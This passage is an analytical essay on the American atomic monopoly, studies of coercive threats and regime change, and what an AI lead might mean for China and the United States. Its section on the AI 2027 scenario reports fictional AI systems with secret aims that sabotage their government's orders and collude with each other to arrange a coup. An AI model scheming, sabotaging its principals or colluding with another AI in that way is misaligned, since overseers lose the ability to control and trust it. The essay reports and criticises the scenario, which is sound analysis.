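| Occupation of Japan, 1945 | Stalin asked for a zone in Japan, Truman refused, and Stalin let the matter rest | Perhaps, though American forces were about to occupy the country anyway |
| Eastern Europe, 1945–48 | Washington pressed for free elections, and communist parties took full control | It had no visible effect |
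| Iran, 1946 | Soviet troops stayed past a deadline of 2 March but left by May | Hard to tell, since Iran also went to the United Nations and offered Moscow an oil agreement |
| Turkish Straits, 1946 | Moscow demanded a share of control, Turkey refused with American and British support, and Moscow dropped the demand | Perhaps |
| International control of atomic energy, from 1946 | Moscow rejected the American plan | It gave Moscow a reason to refuse |
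| Berlin, 1948–49 | Moscow blockaded the western half of the city, and an airlift defeated the blockade | It probably discouraged Moscow from using more force |

Stalin repeatedly backed down from seeking new gains but kept what his army had already occupied. This looks more like deterrence than coercion. Even the bomb's deterrent effect is uncertain, because the United States also had a navy, a strong economy and allies.

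The most direct attempt at atomic pressure was a half-joking threat at a reception in London in September 1945. Secretary of State James Byrnes told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he didn't stop stalling, Byrnes would "pull an atomic bomb out of my hip pocket". The conference they were attending ended without agreement. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes both this exchange and the later deadlock over international control. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was sure that nobody else could arm, while the Soviet proposal included no inspections. Truman's terms would have required Moscow to stop its own project while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Soviet terms would have required Washington to give up its bombs and trust Stalin not to make any.

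Berlin is the most instructive case because the state without the bomb tried to coerce the one that had it. The western powers were building a separate West German state, and on 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land routes to their sectors of the city to make them reconsider. Avey argues that Stalin didn't wait for a bomb of his own because he thought his position in Germany was getting worse too fast. But he chose an isolated place, tested the American reaction first and made few preparations for a wider war. When the airlift succeeded, he accepted defeat even though his army could have taken the city. Soviet leaders feared the bomb in private, though they made light of it in public, and Avey thinks this fear partly explains Stalin's caution. Avey acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that they discussed a nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin.

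### The argument for acting in time

Some prominent people wanted the United States to use its monopoly before it ended. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, the political scientist Quester explains their reasoning that a war fought with a few crude atomic bombs on one side would be terrible, but a later war with hydrogen bombs on both sides would be much worse. Blackwell reviews the book in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* and lists the advocates Quester considers, including Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Leo Szilard, LeMay, and General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project. In April 1948 Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, proposed telling the Soviet Union to leave Berlin and East Germany or have its cities bombed.

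Quester begins with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a surprising inclusion because he was a socialist who had opposed the First World War. Russell worked out the most complete version of the plan. Countries willing to give up the right to make war would form a confederation with control of atomic weapons and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviets refused after time to consider, the confederation could fight them. Russell wrote in October 1945 that "a casus belli would not be difficult to find."

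Scholars still disagree about whether this amounted to advocating war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, points out that a person may threaten war because he expects the threat to succeed. Perkins finds that Russell never called for an unconditional attack and that until 1947 he thought Moscow would probably give in. In March 1948, after a communist coup in Czechoslovakia, Russell offered no opinion on whether it would. In May he wrote privately to Walter Marseille, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war," but he still favoured the threat. The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?*, is more sympathetic and interprets the whole policy as an attempt to prevent a war. Russell himself was less careful to distinguish threatening war from advocating it. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had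 advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (quoted in The Spectator, 1996).

Blitz and Perkins are right that a threat is not the same as an attack, but Russell said in 1959 that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have the bluff called. After an ultimatum, Stalin would have decided whether there was a war. Russell's estimate of Stalin's answer was therefore the most important part of the plan, and it changed from "probably yes" to "probably no" in about three years, although nobody had delivered the ultimatum.

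Russell's aims for the Soviet Union also varied. His public plan would have taken away its right to arm itself and make war but, as Perkins notes, left it free to remain socialist. In the letter to Marseille, where he no longer expected Moscow to yield, he demanded transformation, writing that "Communism must be wiped out".

### Why Truman did not act

The shortage of bombs is enough to explain 1946 and 1947, when the United States would have had about a dozen for an attack. It is a less convincing explanation by 1949, but even then the armed forces doubted that bombing alone would win a war. According to the historian Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

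The Soviet army provided a second kind of protection, because Moscow could respond to an attack by occupying Paris even though it couldn't destroy New York. The army had about 175 divisions, and Britain estimated in March 1949 that the western powers could find about ten to stop it. A policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that the Soviet Union could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. American planners expected to retreat to Britain and Egypt, bomb Soviet industry, and then raise an army to take Europe back. According to Avey, the atomic campaign would have been slow, rather like a repeat of the Second World War with nuclear bombs instead of ordinary ones.

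Quester puts more weight on moral and political restraint. According to Blackwell, he argues that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Truman's conduct fits this fairly well. He seems to have ruled out starting a nuclear war, while accepting that he might fight one. He kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to use them again. But he added that he would do so if necessary, and in September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use them.

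Officials who expected the monopoly to last until 1953 also had no reason to hurry. If they had been right, the United States could have built several hundred bombs before its rival had any. Quester adds that even a successful war would have been only a temporary solution, because any country could eventually build a bomb. Russell wanted a world government for this reason, but most other advocates of preventive war had no comparable plan for what would follow it.

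The years after 1949 help separate these explanations. The American stockpile grew from 170 bombs in 1949 to 1,169 in 1953, so although the monopoly had ended, the gap in usable weapons was much larger than before. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found in *A "Wasting Asset"* that preventive war was a more respectable idea in the American government during this period than people later remembered. The title refers to an advantage that loses value as its owner waits. In 1950 and 1951, many officials thought the country was too weak for a showdown and wanted to rearm first. By 1953 it had rearmed, and President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. He rejected the idea the following year.

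Neither the shortage of bombs nor a mistaken belief that there was plenty of time can explain that decision. Moral restraint remains a good explanation, but so does the Soviet army. The Soviets also had a small but growing nuclear arsenal by then, so Eisenhower's choice doesn't prove Quester right.

### What two hundred threats show

One case can't settle whether nuclear weapons help states to coerce. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's 2017 book on the subject, analyses 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 on which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened force. Several states sometimes made a demand together, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of them. The chapter counts a threat as successful only if the target meets every demand and the challenger doesn't have to use force.

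Threats by nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and those by other states 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in all other cases. After the two political scientists adjusted for military strength, the stakes and other factors, nuclear weapons made no statistically significant difference. Their list of failures includes American demands that North Korea release the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and that Iran release embassy hostages in 1979, but no American threat from the years of monopoly. So the record of 1945 to 1949 mostly shows that Washington didn't make threats, rather than that Moscow defied them.

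Other researchers find that nuclear weapons do help in crises. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal examined 79 pairs of opponents in 36 crises involving at least one nuclear state, and concluded that a state was more likely to prevail if it had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not. The advantage shrank or disappeared when both had them. Matthew Kroenig looked at 52 pairs in 20 crises between nuclear states and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. He called this relationship "strong and unambiguous" in a post for the blog Duck of Minerva.

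The two camps measure different things. Beardsley, Asal and Kroenig use a database of crises, but according to Sechser and Fuhrmann, about 85 per cent of those crises contain no coercive threat. Many studies also count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, although the threat had failed by the time the war began. But a state that avoids a loss in a crisis has gained from its strength even if it never made a demand. Truman's success in keeping West Berlin would count as a crisis victory but not as a successful threat. The combined evidence fits the pattern of 1945 to 1949, when the stronger side often held its ground but seldom made the other side retreat.

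Success rates can also hide the effect of strength. Suppose a strong state demands 90 per cent of a disputed territory and a weak one demands 30 per cent, and each gets what it wants half the time. The strong state gains 45 per cent on average and the weak one 15, despite their equal success rates. A contributor to Duck of Minerva uses this kind of example to argue that nobody can judge the value of nuclear weapons from how often threats succeed. Beardsley makes the related objection in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* that states with great ambitions or dangerous neighbours are more likely to build nuclear weapons and may face harder disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann did check whether nuclear states made unusually big demands and found the opposite. Territory or leadership was at stake in 51 per cent of nuclear states' threats, compared with 72 per cent of other states' threats. This measure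 is crude, though, because a demand for a village and a demand for a province both count as territorial.

#### Threats that were actually nuclear

Almost none of the threats in these studies mentioned nuclear weapons. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state openly or tacitly threatened to use a nuclear weapon unless its target changed its behavior. Three of those threats succeeded. The final version of the paper, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, appeared in Security Studies in June 2026.

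One of the three successes, Japan's surrender in August 1945 after two atomic bombs, falls within the monopoly. Japan was already losing the war, and the Soviet Union attacked its army in the same week, so historians argue about how much the bombs contributed. The second success was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles but obtained an American promise not to invade Cuba. The third was a Soviet threat against China in 1969, when China had a small nuclear arsenal. China agreed to border talks. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that this threat worked but call the Soviet victory "feeble".

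Downes and Glaser distinguish between threats the target could foresee and threats that surprised it. A government that enters a crisis knowing its opponent is stronger has already decided that the issue is worth the risk, so the opponent's strength won't change its mind. A large advantage is more useful when it surprises the target. Japan's leaders did not know about the atomic bomb when they decided to fight on, and it forced them to reconsider. Ten cases are too few to test this argument properly, but it explains why a strong state may fail against the opponents it most wants to influence.

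### Why the weaker side refuses

A threat has to be believable, and carrying out a nuclear threat would usually do the coercer more harm than the demand is worth. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that most demands are for something a nuclear weapon can't seize and might destroy, such as a city or a group of hostages. The attacker would also face sanctions and frightened neighbours, some of which would want nuclear weapons themselves. Molotov had little reason to think Byrnes would destroy Moscow over the wording of a peace treaty. Stalin's spies had probably told him the outline of American war plans, including how much they depended on a long war.

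The target also often cares more about the outcome. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in a German invasion that came through eastern Europe, and it regarded control of the region as protection against another. American leaders wanted free elections in Poland, but not enough to fight for them. The hostage cases show that this imbalance can't be the whole explanation. Iran's security did not depend on holding American diplomats, yet the United States, though vastly stronger, couldn't frighten its government into releasing them quickly.

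A government may also refuse a small demand because it expects a larger one to follow. Russell made this point in 1946 when he argued against yielding to Moscow, writing that appeasement "encourages continually greater demands" until one of them is intolerable. He didn't apply it to his own plan, but a Soviet leader who accepted inspectors under threat of atomic attack would have had to wonder what the Americans would demand the next year, when they had more bombs. The problem gets worse as the coercer gets stronger, because the target has less hope of resisting the next demand. A state with a growing advantage would therefore need some way to show that it would stop making demands, and the monopoly gave Truman no obvious way to do this.

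### How far AI resembles the bomb

The United States had only nine bombs a year after Hiroshima, but a laboratory can copy a finished AI model in hours. A state with a decisive piece of AI software could use it widely at once, so the shortage that held Truman back might not exist. The monopoly is therefore a poor guide to what an AI leader could do in cyberspace, but a better guide to what it could do with drones, satellites and interceptors, which it would have to manufacture. Easy copying also helps a rival catch up. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and find uranium after stealing bomb designs, whereas a state that stole model weights would need only chips to run them.

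AI also has many uses short of war. The bomb gave Byrnes no option between joking about it and destroying a city. A government with much better AI could disrupt a bank or a port for a day, or offer access to new medicines in return for a concession. Such threats are more believable than nuclear ones because the government would lose less by carrying them out, and they needn't provoke the same revulsion. This difference favours the leader, but mainly on smaller matters, because threats mild enough to be credible may not make a government give up something it considers vital. The United States had other means of pressure in 1945 too, including an income per head about five times the Soviet level, and they did not get the Red Army out of Poland.

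The largest difference between the American monopoly and an AI lead today favours the follower, because today's rivals already have nuclear weapons. During the monopoly, the Soviet Union could not strike American cities, yet its army's ability to occupy western Europe was enough to make Washington cautious. A state that tried to coerce China or the United States now would put its own cities at risk. The monopoly therefore probably overstates what an AI lead of the same length would achieve against either country, provided the target's second-strike forces survive.

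It is harder to say whether surprise would help or hurt a state with a lead in AI. Everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, so Stalin could take it into account before he entered a crisis. An AI system might give its owner an ability that the target had never considered. If Downes and Glaser are right, superiority is most likely to produce a concession in that situation. But the leading state would still have to prove it had the ability without giving it away, and it might also be wrong about the size of its lead. American intelligence misjudged the timing of the Soviet bomb by almost four years, even though the project needed mines, reactors and trainloads of calcium. An improvement in a rival laboratory's methods might leave no such evidence.

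If Quester is right that democratic scruples held Truman back, a Chinese government with the same advantage might not share them, so the monopoly may be a better guide to an American lead than to a Chinese one. But a willingness to use force doesn't guarantee that threats succeed. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failures includes China's demand in 1979 that Vietnam end its occupation of Cambodia. Vietnam was poorer than China, shared a border with it and had no nuclear weapons. China invaded to enforce the demand, but Vietnamese troops stayed in Cambodia for another ten years.

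## Whether a state's political system can be changed from outside

An outside power can replace another state's rulers with a government that lasts, as Vietnam did in Cambodia. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978, drove the Khmer Rouge from the capital within two weeks and handed power to Cambodian communists it had chosen. Vietnamese troops stayed to protect the new government, and its party still governs the country. But Cambodia was small and starving, the Khmer Rouge had killed about a fifth of its people, and guerrillas fought on into the late 1990s.

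No foreign power has changed the political system of a nuclear-armed state. Even if an AI lead eliminated the danger of retaliation, the leading state would still have to remove the existing government and build one that could rule in its place.

### What a government loses by yielding

Coercion works best when the target can give something up and carry on. In 1994 the United States persuaded a military junta in Haiti to step down by sending paratroopers towards the island while former president Jimmy Carter negotiated. The junta's leader, Raoul Cédras, moved to Panama, and the American government agreed to rent his houses.

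That bargain had to satisfy only a few officers, whereas the Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, many of whom owe their careers to it. To accept a similar bargain, its leaders would have to trust their successors not to put them on trial. Libya's Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. Eight years later, NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him.

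An American government would find it just as hard to surrender its political system. A president has no authority to abolish the Constitution, and states, courts and army officers could ignore an order to do so. A foreign power would have to defeat or control each of them.

### How often it has worked

Rulers rarely agree to give up power, so states that want to replace a foreign government usually use force or secret operations. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts between 1947 and 1989. She defines a covert attempt as one in which the intervening state hides its role. About 39 per cent of the covert attempts brought the American-backed side to power.

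The method made a large difference. In a 2016 article with slightly different totals, O'Rourke reported that parties with secret American help won 12 of 16 election campaigns and that 9 of 14 coups succeeded, but only 5 of 36 efforts to support rebel groups did. Helping a party win requires competitive elections, and a coup requires officers willing to move against their own government, so neither method is available against a one-party state that watches its army closely. In the early 1950s the CIA dropped agents into China to start a resistance movement. Chinese forces captured them, shot down a plane sent to collect one, and held the CIA officer John Downey for 20 years.

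O'Rourke's success rate measures whether power changed hands. Alexander Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2021) examines what happened next in about 120 cases since 1816 in which one state forced out another's effective ruler. He includes cases in which the country's institutions stayed the same. By his figures, roughly 40 per cent of the countries had a civil war within ten years.

Downes gives two main reasons. The defeated army often breaks up, leaving trained men with weapons and a grievance. The new ruler also has to please a foreign patron and a domestic population that want different things, and risks being overthrown by whichever loses out. Countries that attract foreign intervention tend to be unstable already, so they would have more civil wars anyway. Downes uses statistical comparisons to allow for this, but such comparisons can't remove the problem entirely.

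Installing a democracy is harder than removing a dictator. *Forced to Be Free?* (Downes and Monten, 2013) examined 70 foreign-imposed regime changes in the twentieth century. Elections and new constitutions did little by themselves. Democracy took root mainly in countries that were already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions and had some earlier experience of representative government.

John Owen's *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2010) finds more than 200 cases since 1510 in which a state used force to create, alter or preserve another's political institutions. They cluster in three long contests, between Catholics and Protestants, between monarchists and republicans, and among communists, fascists and liberal democrats. The targets were mostly weaker states. Great powers have seldom remade one another except after a general war, as when Napoleon's enemies restored the Bourbon kings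 in France. A revolution removed that dynasty in 1830.

### Germany and Japan, Iraq and Afghanistan

People who think a victor can build a democracy usually point to West Germany and Japan, and sceptics point to Iraq and Afghanistan. The number of occupying soldiers does not explain why the outcomes differed. The figures below for Germany and Japan come from a 2003 RAND study by James Dobbins and colleagues, and those for Iraq and Afghanistan are rough calculations from troop numbers.

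| Country | Foreign soldiers per 1,000 people | Earlier elections | What happened to the old state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | About 100 in the American zone, 1945 | A democracy from 1919 to 1933 | Occupiers removed leading Nazis but soon relied on German officials | Stable democracy |
| Japan | About 5, late 1945 | An elected parliament from 1890, with party governments until 1932 | Occupiers kept the emperor and ruled through Japanese ministries | Stable democracy |
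| Iraq | About 7, 2003 | Heavily managed elections under a monarchy until 1958 | Occupiers dissolved the army and purged the ruling party | Civil war, then a violent and fragile electoral system |
| Afghanistan | 4 to 5 at the peak, 2011 | A brief experiment in the 1960s | There was little central government to inherit | The Taliban returned to power in 2021 |

Japan had fewer occupying soldiers per person than Iraq. The occupiers needed few because the emperor had told his people to accept defeat, and the Japanese police and civil service kept working. In Iraq, the occupiers dismissed several hundred thousand Iraqi soldiers, and some joined the insurgency. Germany and Japan also had a reason to cooperate with the Americans because they feared the Soviet Union more.

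China looks like a better candidate than Iraq or Afghanistan on some of these measures. It is richer, more than 90 per cent of its people are Han Chinese, and it has a capable civil service. But it has little experience of national elections. The mainland has held competitive elections for a national parliament only twice, in 1912–13 and 1947–48. Taiwan shows that a Chinese-speaking society can become a stable democracy, but its own rulers and opposition brought about the change.

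Occupying China or the United States would take a larger force than any occupation in the historical record. In 1995 the RAND analyst James Quinlivan suggested that keeping order in a hostile country can take about 20 soldiers per 1,000 people. At that ratio, occupying China, with its 1.4 billion people, would take 28 million soldiers, and the United States has about 1.3 million on active duty. Even the ratio used in the occupation of Japan, about 5 per 1,000, would require 7 million. To occupy the United States, which has more guns than people, China would need nearly 7 million soldiers by Quinlivan's ratio, more than three times its active forces.

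### Amodei's "eternal 1991"

Some of the people who expect AI to overcome these obstacles want to avoid an occupation altogether. The best-known plan comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He calls it an "entente strategy", and it has roughly these steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, builds more powerful AI quickly, and blocks or delays its rivals' access to chips and the machines that make them.
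2. It uses the resulting advantage, which might be only temporary, to gain military superiority.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to other countries that support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology.
4. As more countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer.
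5. The coalition uses its better AI to counter propaganda and to provide information and AI services that autocracies can't block or monitor. Over time, people living under those governments push for democracy themselves.

Amodei hopes the result would be an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious competitor left. Aschenbrenner also refers to 1991, but as the year of the Gulf War. Amodei warns that success is far from assured and says he sees no strong reason to think AI by itself favours democracy.

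The Soviet government fell without a foreign invasion. Mikhail Gorbachev had already loosened the party's control, and when hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, elite troops did not carry out the plan to storm the Russian parliament. American military and economic strength probably encouraged Gorbachev to reform, but it did not determine what he did. The political change did not last in Russia, which became an autocracy again within about 15 years.

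The plan's fourth step is coercion, since it calls for adversaries to stop competing but not to dissolve themselves. Transformation comes in the fifth step. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025), a strongly favourable commentary, sets out this order explicitly. Beijing would first receive AI-enhanced goods and services in return for ending its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan, India and its neighbours in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and Chinese citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr adds that the benefits might be so great that the democracies could simply buy those reforms.

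Both men have published the later steps, so the Chinese government can read them. If it expects the first bargain to lead to its own removal, it has good reason to refuse, however generous the terms. The coalition could promise to leave Chinese censorship alone, but it would face what political scientists call a commitment problem because, like Truman during the atomic monopoly, it would have no obvious way to bind itself as it grew stronger.

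Amodei described a "stronger version" of his position in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), in which autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that this seemed to mean the Chinese Communist Party could not continue to exist. Amodei replied that he had been exploring the view and did not necessarily endorse it. He said that if democracies committed to overthrowing every authoritarian government, those governments would act now in ways that could cause instability. He still thought the interventionist view might turn out to be right.

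#### Tegmark's objection

The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that if the West races to build artificial general intelligence, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner would be no better off than the loser. He expects someone to build such AI before anyone knows how to control it, in which case neither government would rule the world. He notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that AI could escape control, but they expect to prevent it.

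Tegmark proposes that countries develop "tool AI", controllable systems that do specific jobs, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Each government would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft, and would forbid more general AI until its makers could show quantitatively that it was safe. The United States and China could later align their rules and press other countries to follow. He thinks both would become far richer this way than either could by dominating the other.

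Whether this defeats Amodei's plan depends on which danger is greater. One reader commented on the essay that people who fear permanent dictatorship more than runaway AI will accept a race that Tegmark considers mad. Tegmark's alternative also relies on both governments believing that uncontrolled AI would destroy them, and a government that thought its own engineers could control it might still race. But his criticism of the plan's first step stands even if one doubts his certainty about the outcome. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* argues that Amodei overlooks the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. A coalition that openly hopes for a repeat of the Soviet collapse of 1991 would look aggressive to Beijing whatever its members intended.

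### A coup by the Party's own AI

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a transformation of China in detail. In the "slowdown" ending, one of two, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, suspects that its best AI is working against it. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down, and the company replaces the AI with models whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile, the president makes rival American companies sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent.

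AI 2027 describes a scenario in which the Chinese company DeepCent continues development and builds a superintelligence with secret aims of its own. This AI is weaker than the American one and has less computing power, so the two sides make a deal that gives it resources in deep space in return for its cooperation. Around 2030, large protests for democracy break out in China. The Party tells its AI to suppress them, but the AI sabotages the effort. Drones then help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow. The American and Chinese systems had planned all this for years.

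This scenario avoids the usual causes of failure. Without an invasion, no defeated army turns to insurgency, and Beijing never faces an attack that would trigger nuclear retaliation. But it works only if the Party has given control of its security forces to an AI that is disloyal to it, while the American AI remains loyal. That combination is possible, because a government that is behind might well take more risks with safety. Still, the scenario is a poor basis for policy, because Washington couldn't know in advance which country's AI would be loyal.

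If the Chinese AI were loyal, the same technology would produce the opposite result. The scenario warns of dictators with loyal AI security services, and describes how AI could fake elections or steer voters so effectively that faking them would be unnecessary. After a coup arranged by two superintelligences, Chinese voters would have trouble proving that their own elections hadn't been faked or steered.

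The AI Futures Project says that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is not a recommendation. Its proposal, *AI 2040* (2026), has the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040, so it needs the Chinese government as a partner.

### What automated enforcement would change

Occupiers have usually depended on local people to police a country and tell them who was dangerous. Without that help, they often had little idea what was happening around them. In 2006 the Iraq Study Group, a panel appointed by Congress, found that only six of the roughly 1,000 staff at the American embassy in Baghdad spoke fluent Arabic. AI translation would largely remove the language barrier. Amodei's 2026 essay goes much further and describes a hypothetical AI that reads all of a country's electronic messages, lists everyone who disagrees with the government, and sends an armed drone to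 follow each citizen.

An occupier with such tools might not need 28 million soldiers. It could find former officers before they organised a rebellion, and it could sustain the occupation for decades, whereas the American public tired of the war in Afghanistan. It might even capture the target's cameras and databases intact. If AI became as powerful as Amodei expects, the historical failure rates would therefore be a less reliable guide to whether a foreign power could keep control of a country.

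The target's rulers would get much of this technology first, however, and they might not need the best of it. Patel, talking to Amodei, imagined a North Korea whose AI is far worse than everyone else's but still good enough to keep the regime in place. By the time the leading state was strong enough to attempt a transformation, the target might already have automated its police and made itself safe from a coup or uprising, which would have been the easiest way to change its political system. The leading state would then have to break those systems by force or hacking, and the target's government would be expecting the attempt.

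Automated enforcement also produces obedience without consent. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million, and the imposed communist government lasted 40 years. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Soviet troops stayed in their barracks, and the East German forces let the march pass, though they had prepared to stop it. The border opened a month later. Four decades of close surveillance had not made people want the system, but how little support remained became clear only when human police and soldiers held back.

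Automated police in Leipzig would have followed their orders. A government imposed from outside and protected by such police could perhaps survive indefinitely without anyone's support, which would be enough for an occupier that wanted a dictatorship. But if a democratic occupier let the people it had conquered vote freely, they might choose a nationalist government that threw it out, and if it used surveillance to prevent that, it would have replaced one police state with another. Amodei himself says that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. AI therefore makes it easier to impose an autocracy than a democracy, so on this point China could use a lead to transform a rival more easily than the United States could, if a Chinese government wanted to.

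### Changing a country without an army

#### Persuasion

Amodei puts most of his hope in information. Many people in an autocracy may dislike the government without realising how many others do. Once everyone knows that everyone else is unhappy, protest becomes much safer. Amodei cites Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia in 2000, and imagines every citizen having a superhuman AI version of him that dictators couldn't block. But Milošević had just lost an election, and the police mostly stood aside when crowds stormed parliament. China's leaders don't face a national election they could lose, and automated police wouldn't stand aside.

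In an experiment published in 2019, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free tools for bypassing the Chinese government's internet controls. Nearly half never used them, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites. When the researchers encouraged students to read foreign news for a few months, many kept reading it afterwards, and their political views changed considerably. But they passed on little of what they learned to their roommates. A persuasive AI companion might provide similar encouragement, but it would have to reach people on devices and networks that the government controls. Even people who became more critical of the government would be far from able to remove it.

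Amodei worries that AI propaganda and surveillance might be enough to take over a country without creating an obvious moment for a nuclear response. This is the most serious way around nuclear deterrence, because no government would launch missiles over a gradual change in public opinion. It would probably work better against an open society than a closed one, since Americans use foreign apps freely while China blocks most foreign platforms. No country has ever persuaded another out of its political system in this way, so expecting it to happen means assuming that AI will become much more persuasive than any past propaganda.

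#### Economic dependence

A country that needs another's medicine or computing power may change its laws to get them. In 1997 the European Union left Slovakia out of the first group of former communist countries it chose for membership talks because of the Slovak prime minister's conduct. He lost power after the 1998 election, and Slovakia joined in 2004. The pressure succeeded because Slovak voters wanted to join and could vote him out.

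Rulers who don't face voters can decide that independence is worth more than the benefits the coalition offers. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Chinese leaders may understand the risks of AI and still prefer weaker systems of their own to an international project that loosens the Party's control. Trade with the United States made China much richer without making it democratic, as Amodei acknowledges. He also told Patel that democracies could sell cures for diseases to authoritarian countries while withholding chips and data centres. That may be the humane policy, but the coalition can't use cures as a reward for reform if autocracies can buy them without reforming.

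#### Emulation

Governments also copy systems that seem to work. Japan's leaders modelled much of their 1889 constitution on Prussia's, although Prussia had no means of forcing them to. Owen argues that the long ideological contests he studied ended when one system had visibly outperformed the others, and that Soviet communism lost its appeal abroad as the Soviet economy fell behind. Other countries might likewise copy the political system of a state that led in AI if the technology made its people healthier and richer. If AI instead brought that state mass unemployment and political turmoil, they might be less willing to copy its system.

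Emulation carries the least risk of war because the target's own leaders decide to change, but they also choose what to copy. Deng Xiaoping toured factories in Japan in October 1978 and visited Singapore the next month. China soon opened special zones for foreign investment and export manufacturing, but the Communist Party kept its monopoly on power.

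## Whether China would impose its political system on others

The Chinese Communist Party has imposed its political system on Tibet and, to a large extent, on Hong Kong, both of which it considers parts of China. It has never done so in a country it recognises as foreign, although under Mao Zedong it armed revolutionaries abroad who hoped to set up their own communist governments. It is harder to say whether that pattern would hold if China became much stronger than every other country.

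Arguments about China's aims often treat evidence of one kind of conduct as evidence of another. For example, punishing airlines for how they describe Taiwan is interference with speech abroad, but it is weak evidence that a government would try to run the United States. Distinguishing five kinds of conduct helps avoid this confusion.

| Conduct | Clearest evidence for it | Clearest evidence of limits |
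|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Tibet in 1950, and the threat to take Taiwan by force | Chinese troops left Vietnam in 1979 after less than a month |
| Overthrow of foreign governments | Arms for communist rebels in South-East Asia | No clear case since about 1990 |
| Promotion of its own model | Party-funded training for African politicians | Xi Jinping's statements that China will not export its system |
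| Support for existing autocrats | Vetoes at the United Nations, loans, surveillance equipment | Votes for UN sanctions on Iran, North Korea and Libya |
| Pressure on speech abroad | Threats to companies and bounties on exiles | A focus on Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong and the Party's own reputation |

### Wars, rebels and claimed territory

Panickssery, who considers the fear of a Chinese takeover unfounded, writes that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border or tried to overthrow a foreign government by covert means. Both claims are wrong. The Ming admiral Zheng He captured a Sri Lankan ruler around 1411 and took him back to China. That episode is too old to matter much now, but Mao's record is recent. The political scientist Weiss (2019) acknowledges in *A World Safe for Autocracy?* that China tried to export revolution under Mao. It armed the Communist Party of Burma and hosted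 a radio station that urged Malaysians to rebel. In the 1980s, after Mao's death, it also armed the Khmer Rouge against the government that Vietnam had installed in Cambodia.

The point about borders is less reassuring than it sounds, because China has 14 land neighbours and a state can conquer a great deal of territory by taking one neighbour after another.

Since 1949 China has fought in Korea (1950–53) and against India (1962), the Soviet Union (1969) and Vietnam (1979). It also took islands from South Vietnam in 1974 and reefs from Vietnam in 1988. It installed no new government in any of these conflicts, though in Korea it rescued an existing communist one. Denny Roy, a specialist in Asian security, suggests in Asia Times that Mao intervened there partly because he feared his own new regime would not survive the political pressure of an American ally on its border. If so, a government's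 concern for its security at home can lead it to fight a large war abroad.

Beijing has been more willing to impose political control in places it regards as Chinese. Its troops entered Tibet in 1950, and the next year it pressured the Tibetans into signing an agreement in which it promised to leave their political system alone. After an uprising in 1959, it dissolved the Tibetan government. In 1984 it promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its own system for 50 years after the 1997 handover. After huge protests there in 2019, it imposed a national security law in 2020. The following year it cut the directly elected seats in Hong Kong's legislature from half the total to 20 out of 90.

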